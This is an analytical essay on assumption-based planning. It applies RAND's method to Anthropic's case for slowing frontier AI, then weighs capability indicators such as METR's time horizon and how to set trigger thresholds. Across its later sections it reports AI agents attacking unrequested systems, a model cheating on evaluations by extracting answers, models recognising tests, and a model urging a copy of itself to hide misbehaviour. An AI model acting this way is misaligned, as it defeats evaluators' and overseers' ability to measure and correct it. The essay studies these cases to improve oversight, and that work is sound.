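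To prove that a plan depends on an unstated assumption, an analyst has to identify the passages that rely on it, explain what would go wrong if it were false, and show that the plan contains nothing for that case. The authors' speeches, testimony and earlier studies can help, and so can the authors themselves, if they are willing to talk.

### The two tests, as RAND used them on the Army

To find out whether a plan depends on an assumption, planners suppose that the assumption is false and ask whether the plan would have to change much. The Army's planners assumed that American forces would fight alongside those of other nations, and the Army had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing for this. Surprisingly, the plan didn't depend on that assumption, because the Army would fight the same way if it had to fight alone. The plan depended heavily on the assumption that the Army's long-range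 weapons would be effective, because the planned way of fighting relied on them.

These examples come from RAND's work on Army 21, the Army's attempt to plan thirty years ahead. The researchers chose a draft doctrine from September 1990, read the documents, interviewed the team that wrote them, and agreed with the team on a list of 23 assumptions. The documents stated 15 of these and left 8 implicit. The researchers later looked back at a sample from the list and thought that only the implicit assumptions in it were arguably load-bearing. If that is typical, people who test only a plan's stated assumptions will miss most of the load-bearing ones.

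The test for vulnerability covers only the plan's lifetime, because almost any assumption will fail eventually. Within that period, it includes any plausible cause of failure, even an unlikely one. American plans had long assumed that the Army would keep large forces in Europe. That could have changed if an enemy had overrun Europe, the Europeans had asked the Americans to leave, or voters at home had demanded the troops back. It changed because the threat disappeared, which planners wouldn't have picked as the likeliest cause. For this reason, Dewar and colleagues want planners to collect the ways an assumption could fail before discarding any as unlikely.

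To collect assumptions for Army 21, RAND asked 16 colleagues, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years and knew only that no major nuclear war had happened. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions before guessing what the Army now did and how it fought. The 2002 book calls this the Rip Van Winkle technique. Each person wrote a list of questions, saw everybody else's, wrote a new list, and then ranked the questions and explained how each bore on the Army's way of fighting. Fourteen of the 16 finished the exercise.

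The exercise works because people who can ask only ten questions choose things that could have changed. One question was whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman, which the researchers matched with the assumption that the Army would keep a primary role in global stability. They took four such pairs forward. They had no systematic way to match questions to assumptions and admitted that they relied on hard thinking. All the participants worked at RAND, although Dewar and colleagues think outsiders may be better at this step because it needs breadth more than knowledge of the organisation.

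If too many assumptions survive both tests, planners can rank them by risk, which Dewar and colleagues define roughly as importance multiplied by the probability of failure. They advise doing this with the organisation's leaders and late in the process, because an early estimate could have led planners to drop the disappearing threat in Europe from the list. Lessonist dismisses precise odds for unique events as mostly guesswork. Ratings of "high", "medium" and "low" are probably precise enough to decide which assumptions need a trigger first.

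Iley and Bil, in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, criticize the method for having no explicit step for the causes of failure and no continuing review after planning ends. The first criticism seems too strong, given how much effort RAND put into collecting ways plans can fail, but the second is fairer. Dewar concedes that he can't easily count the surprises the method has prevented, and most of the evidence comes from his own cases. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume endless economic growth. He was taken aback, then agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. This case is some evidence that the method finds overlooked assumptions, but little evidence that finding them changes the outcome.

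### The case for pacing the frontier

The strategy that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in September 2026 suits this analysis because he states several of its assumptions openly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on developers to slow the improvement of AI models, without halting it, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

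Amodei's plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. On November 30 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines possible legislation and announces some voluntary measures, including a delay to Anthropic's next large training run.

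The most basic assumption is that developers can build AI safely at all. Amodei concedes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but writes that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". By his own account, Anthropic's plan depends on this assumption, since he adds that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He also assumes that a moderate slowdown gives safety work enough time. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would also use the time for better-run operations, more testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too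 weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, and that today's models are a "gold mine" for such work. This explains why extra time is worth more now than in 2023, but it isn't evidence that the work will take two years rather than ten.

Two more assumptions are about how far ahead developers are. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He used these figures to show that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, which requires only an upper limit on the lead. A strategy of slowing down also needs a lower limit, because a lead that is rarely more than 12 months might sometimes be two months.

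The figure for China is reasonable for now. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a figure of about seven months for the average gap from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and adds roughly two months because American developers often keep their best models in-house for a while. But the gap can change quickly. Anthropic (2025) estimated in written answers to Congress that one Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6.

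The plan depends less on how far apart the American companies are. A company two years ahead of the others could slow down alone, which would make the plan easier. If the companies were level, one that slowed alone would immediately fall behind, but Amodei already wants them to slow down together.

Amodei's fifth assumption is that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". These two claims need separate tests. Whether a long pause is feasible depends on what governments and companies will agree to, which events could change. (Short pauses are feasible, since OpenAI held back one form of training for two weeks in the summer.) Whether a pause is desirable depends partly on his other assumptions, including that developers can build AI safely, and partly on how much he values AI's benefits. He would still have these reasons to oppose a pause if one became feasible,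 so his opposition rests only partly on infeasibility.

Asking what belief justifies each action shows that the plan depends on another assumption, that something will slow Chinese developers too. Amodei wants to gain a year or two, but he also writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, and the American lead is rarely more than a year. Suppose Chinese developers would reach some critical level of capability seven months after the Americans. If the Americans slow down enough to arrive a year late and the Chinese carry on as before, the Chinese get there five months ahead. If the Americans arrive two years late, the Chinese are 17 months ahead.

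### The dispute over time and over China

NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes Amodei's proposals. He wants the United States to refuse to sell China advanced AI chips, stop smuggling, and prevent unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. But Washington has to be careful, because China can respond by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need. China has also kept narrowing the AI gap despite the existing controls.

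The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, doubts that measures inside the United States will be enough. In the group's December 1 reply, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) accepts the aim of making the risks very small but argues that this would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems. Because the American lead is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, he concludes that the world probably needs international coordination, and he would rather pause AI research now and try to negotiate it.

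Some of this disagreement comes from different standards. In September, Amodei claimed that a year or two could *greatly reduce* the risk, while Lifland is asking how long it would take to make it *very small*. Both could be right. As a made-up example, suppose two years of work cut the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 5. That would be a great reduction, but most people would still find 5 percent appalling. The two views conflict only if someone claims that a year or two could make the risk very small. Before arguing about the length of a slowdown, the two sides would need to agree on how much risk should be left at the end of it.

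The claim that Amodei relies on domestic measures is a guess about an implicit assumption. Lifland acknowledges that Amodei never states it, and infers it from how seldom the November essay mentions international coordination. The essay's main proposals, American legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic, support his reading. But Amodei made coordination with authoritarian governments one of his three steps in September and repeated it in November. RAND's researchers could settle such a question by asking the people who drafted the plan, whereas here Amodei would have to answer in public.

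ChinaTalk gives a reason, which neither of them relies on, that the United States could perhaps regulate without a deal. Chinese developers make some of their progress by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, and they can buy data and training environments a few months later for much less money. The article estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American developers slow down, the Chinese will have fewer new models to learn from and may slow down as well.

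This is plausible, but the estimate depends on scarce evidence about how much distillation helps. Even if Chinese developers lost all of that help, a lead of 13 or 14 months would let the Americans take one extra year and stay only a month or two ahead. If they took two extra years, they would end up almost a year behind.

### Ranking the six assumptions

| Rank | Assumption | Load | Vulnerability | Can anyone check it within a year? |
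|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An extra year or two gives safety work enough time | High | High | Partly |
| 2 | Something will slow Chinese developers too | High | High | Partly |
| 3 | Chinese models trail by about 6 to 12 months | High | High | Yes |
| 4 | The right choices can make the risks very small | High | Medium | No |
| 5 | Stopping or pausing is infeasible | Medium | Medium | Only if it is false |
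| 6 | American developers are within a few months of each other | Low | Medium | Yes |

The ratings are judgments, and Lifland or Amodei would probably change some of them. The most basic assumption, that developers can make AI safe, carries more load than any other. It comes fourth partly because both sides of this dispute treat very small risks as achievable in principle, and disagree about how long that would take and who would have to cooperate. It also fits the vulnerability test badly. RAND designed that test for assumptions that events can overturn, such as the Army's presence in Europe, but whether developers can make AI safe may already be fixed, so that events can only reveal the answer.

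The two distances are the easiest to check. Every few months, testers can run the best Chinese and American models on the same tasks and measure how old an American model is by the time a Chinese one matches it. Evaluators inside the companies could include unreleased models. The assumption about slowing China is harder to check, because American delays have so far lasted only weeks or months, and a small change in the timing of Chinese releases could have many causes.

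To test the assumption about time, researchers could write down now what they expect a year of extra work to achieve. If they achieve only a small part of it, the estimate of a year or two becomes doubtful, although success wouldn't prove it right. A verified agreement to pause would show that pausing was feasible, but twelve months of failed talks wouldn't show that it was infeasible.

### How the search goes wrong

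Planners can do all this and still produce a useless list, often because they word an assumption so loosely that no event could contradict it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities people mean when they talk about leading in AI, by how much, and for how long. Without answers, a government can claim to be ahead whatever happens. Anthropic has described Chinese developers as "not far behind" in model intelligence, which would be true if the gap were three months and arguably if it were eighteen. Lifland's "many years" is vague in the same way, as is "very small".

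Promises can be vague too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's training delay lasts until the company is satisfied with its safety work, and that only the company decides what that means.

Planners can fix this by rewriting the assumption so that evidence could disprove it. The assumption about China, for example, might become "Through the end of 2027, no Chinese model will outscore the best American model from six months earlier on an agreed set of tests." People will argue about the tests, but they will be able to observe the results.

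Lists can also grow too long. Dewar and colleagues give no maximum, but say that 2,000 assumptions is clearly too many. A close reader of Amodei's essays could soon find thirty. He assumes that evaluators can recognise unsafe practices, that legislators can act in time, and that rival companies can coordinate without breaking competition law. He also assumes that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers some support for this. According to WSOC-TV, it estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase is probably due to AI. IFP, an American think tank, also finds evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but is less sure how much faster capabilities will grow as a result.

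This last assumption belongs on a full list, and some people would put it among the first six. It ranks lower here because the attack by OpenAI's agents would be a reason for caution even if progress weren't accelerating. Dewar and colleagues argue that planners shouldn't make such cuts alone. Dropping an assumption means deciding not to prepare for its failure, so an organisation's leaders should make that decision or explicitly delegate it.

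The hardest assumptions to deal with are those that an organisation can't question without questioning itself. The Army's planners, for example, assumed that there would still be an Army. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic has such an assumption too. He complains that Amodei asserts that good choices can make AI safe without arguing for it, and says that Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei founded the company on the theory that a careful developer at the frontier could make the whole industry safer, which is hard to defend if care can't make the technology safe enough.

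ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* similarly criticises Anthropic for assuming that only a short time remains to shape the competition with China. If AI took a decade or more to have its effect, the controls Anthropic favours would bring fewer benefits, and their drawbacks would matter more.

A motive for believing something isn't evidence that it is false, and Amodei deserves some credit because few chief executives write down the belief that would make them stop. But his promise to stop specifies only the action, which is one part of a trigger. It depends on a change of belief by the people with the most to lose from changing their minds. For assumptions like this, Dewar and colleagues recommend an occasional review, in private if necessary, and a list that gives dissenters a legitimate way to make their case. Anthropic could ask sceptics inside and outside the company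 to write down what they would expect to see by the end of 2027 if a year or two were not enough, then ask Amodei which of those observations would change his mind.

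## Choosing what to watch

If Anthropic's sceptics did write down what they expect to see by the end of 2027, many of their observations would make poor indicators. A serious accident would be convincing, but it would come too late for anyone to prepare. A senior researcher might lose confidence early enough, but nobody outside the company could check that. A good indicator passes four tests:

1. It moves before the assumption fails, with enough time left to act.
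2. People can measure it often enough to notice the movement.
3. It is hard to game, both for the developer and for the AI system.
4. Someone without a stake in the answer can read it.

The estimate of how long Singapore would have to wait for the fleet changed early enough, and planners revised it often enough, to serve as a trigger. But the Chiefs of Staff were the ones reading it, and it called their own plan into question.

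How often to check depends on how fast things are changing. The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, was meant to be annual. The first edition appeared in January 2025, but its leaders published an update by October because, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, one report a year couldn't keep up. In those months, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days, rose from about 10 percent to about 25 percent.

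### METR's time horizon

The best-known indicator of AI capability is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it because it was unclear what scores on ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) meant for real work.

METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

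p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, p is the agent's chance of success, b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.

The horizon measures difficulty, so it doesn't show how long an agent can work alone. It also averages very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

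The time horizon worked well as an indicator for a while. In late 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range is less than a working day, which helped METR conclude that the model was a low-risk step up from its predecessor.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks behind METR's time horizons are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR accepts much of the first objection, because its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. The second objection matters more for setting a trigger. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the human times and found that errors in them could plausibly move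 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the estimated rate of growth hardly changed. A trigger set at 40 hours might therefore fire when the true figure was anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. A trigger that compared two models on the same tasks would be much safer, because most of the error would cancel out.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of real research task that agents complete 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. That error is far too large for forecasting, but it may help a trigger, since an indicator that is ahead of real work gives people advance warning. They can only use the warning if the gap is fairly steady, however, and Naam finds that it is growing.

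### How the time horizon reached its ceiling

To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) shows that it was already running low on hard tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, the best models could do many of them, and METR was building longer ones. The enlarged suite that METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

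The formula shows why this is a problem. If b is 1 and a model completes 70 percent of the 16-hour tasks, its horizon is about 37 hours. If it completes 90 percent, its horizon is 144 hours. With ten such tasks, two extra successes would nearly quadruple the horizon.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. On May 8, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

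METR (2026) ran into a second problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent setup, for example by extracting the expected answer instead of solving the task. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
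|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that under METR's standard rule, the model looked roughly level with Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos. That rule is sensible for measuring what a model achieves honestly, but it lowers a model's measured horizon each time the model cheats on a task it could have solved. A very capable model that cheats a lot may therefore stay below the trigger's threshold.

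Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend still suggested to METR that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art, and METR didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research. METR may well have been right, but OpenAI had supplied the scores, and a trend is useful only if it continues, which is one of the things a capability indicator is supposed to check.

METR published a new task suite on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. On the tasks with checkable answers, recent models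 such as GPT-6 Astra can do work that would take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

The two suites aren't strictly comparable, but an estimate of one work week for a later, stronger model suggests that 270 hours was far too high for GPT-5.6 Sol, which nobody could have known in June. For more than six months after METR's notice, there was no reliable way to tell whether a model had met a trigger set above 16 hours.

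### Benchmarks and composite indexes

Ordinary benchmarks stop being useful sooner. According to QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, the best score on FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, about 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of problems, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared it saturated. A score of 5 percent doesn't show whether a model is close to solving the other problems, and two models of very different ability can both score 98 percent.

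Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on a harder benchmark aren't comparable with scores on the saturated one it replaces, so switching usually means starting a new trend. METR's scale has an advantage here because hours mean the same thing on a longer task. Even so, when METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, though the models hadn't changed. Anyone who relies on such a measure should insist that the evaluator run old models on the new tasks before retiring the old tasks.

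Epoch's Capabilities Index avoids saturation by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so harder tests can separate models that max out the easier ones. It still works for the newest models; in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored level with Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Its weakness is that a point on the index has no meaning of its own. A board member can picture a week of programming but will struggle to say what a system can do at 167 that it couldn't do at 150.

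Public indexes also mainly cover public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the recent speed-up at Anthropic is clear only when the data include models the company hasn't released. The assumption that AI isn't yet accelerating its own development could therefore become false inside a company months before the public figures change.

### What developers report about themselves

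Developers can see unreleased models and can measure every month, so their own figures have an advantage on the first two tests but are much weaker on the other two.

OpenAI's agents succeed at 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), but the company warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figure would understate the agents' improvement if staff now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to delegate only what agents do well. OpenAI could settle this by giving each new model the same fixed sample of old tasks alongside the live ones.

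The same article shows how much depends on the choice of measure. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of its computing power. Yet staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models. A planner who assumes that AI is not yet essential to research should probably watch how much staff would give up to keep their agents, while one who assumes that people still set the direction of research should watch the share of key ideas credited to people. The success rate doesn't test either assumption very well.

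Anthropic's index estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. A new model may give higher ratings than the old one for the same work, or may misjudge the same things as the model whose work it is rating. Anthropic's interests could also bias the figure in either direction, since a high one impresses investors and a low one avoids awkward questions about safeguards. Anthropic could use the same model for every rating and have outsiders rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings.

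Neither company has tied its figures to any action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

Outside evaluators help, but how much depends on the terms they work under. METR gets free computing credits but no money from the big developers, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR later spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the reasoning behind one of the main estimates,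 as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

### When a model recognises the test

A trigger based on a test depends on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. If the model can tell that it is being tested, a low score might mean that it lacks the ability, or that it has it but didn't use it. Good behaviour is equally hard to interpret. Misreading either result is dangerous because it keeps the trigger from firing. The problem also tends to get worse over time, since more capable models are usually better at noticing tests.

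METR observed substantial awareness of being tested in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. These observations alone don't show that either model hid anything, but they make a reassuring test result weaker evidence.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. The amount of detected misbehaviour is therefore a poor trigger on its own, because people can read either a rise or a fall as good or bad news. Planners need a separate measure of how much of the misbehaviour monitors catch.

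### Early signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains. They want developers to track how many experiments AI agents run and for how long, how much of the code agents write, how often they make mistakes, and what kinds of problems researchers give them. Developers would then share the results in a standard form. OpenAI has similarly called on laboratories to monitor and disclose signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

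*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect how much automation is happening, or whether people can still oversee it. It proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert controls, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. The capital share is attractive because accountants can audit it and a model can't influence it by behaving differently in a test. It would rise if agents were replacing researchers, because money would move from salaries to computing. It would also rise if chips became more expensive or the company trained a larger model, so anyone using it as a trigger would need to know why it rose before acting.

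Measures of this sort can change very fast. OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from half a day, and the median researcher's daily spending on them rose from $1,500 in September to about $2,400 in October. But these are measures of input, and a company could spend ten times as much on agents and get little for it.

METR has tried to measure results and costs together with its "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this as the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher produce the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent of extra speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had horizons between zero and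 $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent, while GPT-5 made no real progress. The metric has no obvious ceiling and is close to what planners care about, but so far it covers one small project, and METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain.

Other candidate measures are less ready to use. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. This could give early notice, because a base model exists before developers train it to act as an agent, but outsiders would need access to the model to check the figures. *Comprehension Audits* objects that none of the published measures covers whether staff still understand the work that agents do. It also notes that defect counts, another proposed measure, show damage only after it has happened. Staff being unable to explain last month's experiments would be an earlier sign.

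### Preparing for an indicator to fail

None of the main candidates passes all four tests.

| Indicator | Early | Frequent | Hard to game | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Yes, below its ceiling | Partly | Partly | Yes, for public models |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | No longer | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Epoch's index | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, for public models |
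| OpenAI's task success rate | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's index | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Capital share of research spending | Unclear | Quarterly at best | Mostly | With an audit |

METR's time horizon only partly meets the frequency criterion because an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks and METR skips some models. In September, METR's chart still had no result for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

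Using several indicators can help, but they need to fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three indicators has a 30 percent chance of missing a real failure. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it less than 3 percent of the time. If the same flaw causes all their misses, such as tasks that the models recognise as tests, the chance is still 30 percent. The time horizon and Epoch's index both rely largely on problems with checkable answers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. A test score, an audited spending figure and a staff survey run by outsiders would be a better set.

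More indicators also mean more false alarms. If each has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance that at least one of the three goes off is 27 percent, but the chance that two do is under 3 percent. A developer could reasonably start a review when one indicator crosses its threshold and take the full action when two do.

Incident reports are a useful second source of evidence because they come from ordinary work and can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI monitored its internal systems and shared incidents it found with METR, including attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, which measuring time horizons would not have revealed. But incidents often come late, and a company decides what to look for and what to disclose. A falling count might mean safer models or less thorough monitoring. Developers can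 tell these apart by planting harmless incidents, as in the test of code reviewers, and publishing the share that their monitors catch.

Every indicator also needs a replacement rule, written while the indicator still works. The rule should define failure, such as a confidence interval whose upper bound is more than five times its lower bound, and name the replacement measure. METR's time horizon had failed that test by February, when the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The rule would have given anyone relying on the time horizon three months' more notice than METR's own warning did.

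### Should a broken indicator count as a trigger?

There is a good argument that a broken indicator should itself count as a trigger. Capability tests often break because improved models finish all the hard tasks, find ways to cheat, or recognise the test. The failure is then some evidence that the assumption being monitored is failing too. And if nothing happens when an indicator breaks, a developer that wants to keep going has little reason to replace it.

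But indicators also break for reasons that don't make AI more dangerous, such as an evaluator running out of staff, losing access to a model or finding a mistake in its tasks. Developers who knew that a broken indicator would stop their work might choose one that could never break, such as a vague internal judgment. Evaluators might also feel pressure not to report that an indicator had broken. METR could easily post its notice about the 16-hour limit because nobody had to halt a training run as a result.

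The failure trigger should probably require something less than a halt. The developer might have 90 days to agree with its evaluator on a replacement. If it missed the deadline, it would have to act as though the threshold had been crossed, unless the evaluator confirmed that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the model. Counted from METR's notice of May 8, the deadline would have fallen on August 6, more than three months before the new suite appeared.

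Whether that would have been an overreaction depends on the action. METR didn't think in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was a great leap, so halting all training in August might have achieved little. Requiring human approval for every change agents proposed to training code would have disrupted far less, and would have been easy to defend after the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. The evaluator should decide when an indicator is broken, and its contract should guarantee payment and access whatever it decides.

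## Setting the threshold

Once people have an indicator they trust, they have to pick the value at which they will act. If they set it too high, the trigger fires too late for them to do anything, while repeated false alarms from a value set too low eventually lead people to ignore it. Short calculations help them work out how much warning they need and how sure they have to be before acting.

### Leaving enough time

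Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some respect at a known level of an indicator, and the best model's score doubles every D months. A developer tests its models every T months and needs B months to build a safeguard. In the worst case, its models pass the threshold the day after a test. Nobody finds out for T months, and the safeguard takes another B months. By then the score has doubled (B + T)/D times, so the highest safe threshold is

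threshold = dangerous level / 2^((B + T)/D)

The table works this out for a safeguard that takes nine months to build, with tests every three months. It uses a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of one person's work, as the dangerous level.

| Doubling time | Divide the dangerous level by | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 | 49 hours |
| 4 months | 8 | 20 hours |
| 89 days | 17 | 9 hours |

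All three doubling times have had serious support. METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, then in January 2026 estimated 89 days since 2024. Several later estimates, including Anthropic's, are close to four months. The choice makes a large practical difference. For much of 2026, a threshold of 20 or 49 hours would have been beyond METR's 16-hour limit, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed the 9-hour threshold in February.

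Developers rarely publish how long a safeguard takes to build, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives one example. In February 2026 the company set out to build a method for finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons advice. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug-bounty programme. Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027, about ten and a half months, and had only "moderate confidence" of success. It finished in seven and a half months. With a four-month doubling time, the planned schedule means dividing the threshold by 6, and the actual one means dividing it by 3.7. Any gap between tests would increase both divisors. A planner in February should have used 6, because the project could just as easily have overrun.

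Shortening the interval between tests by a month allows the threshold to rise as much as shortening the building time by a month. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent rounds had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. If capability doubles every four months, the extra three months require a threshold 40 percent lower. Better tests may justify the longer interval, but only if the developer also lowers the threshold.

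Starting early helps much more. If a developer has already done six of the nine months' work, it can divide by 2.8 instead of 8. It can also slow down. In November 2026, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build the next one, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. A score that doubles every four months grows by 8 percent in 14 days and by 41 to 67 percent in 60 to 90 days, so the shorter wait adds very little warning.

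The calculation has two weak points. The chosen danger level may be little more than a guess. The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time, which will shorten if AI begins to speed up its own development. If scores double every four months for half a year and every two months after that, the planner should have divided by 23 instead of 8.

Problems like these led Anthropic to give up a fixed margin. Its first safety framework required a sixfold buffer in the scale of training between the models it tested and the level of concern. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise buffer. That is a fair objection to any single number, but a developer that acts before reaching the danger always has some margin, and nobody can check whether it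 is enough unless the developer states its size.

### How an assumption from 2025 turned out

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a planner could reasonably have assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every 207 days. METR's later table gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. Reaching 12 hours from there takes 1.75 doublings, or 362 days, so the planner would have expected the first 12-hour horizon in August 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, in February 2026. That was six months early and implies a doubling time of roughly 100 days.

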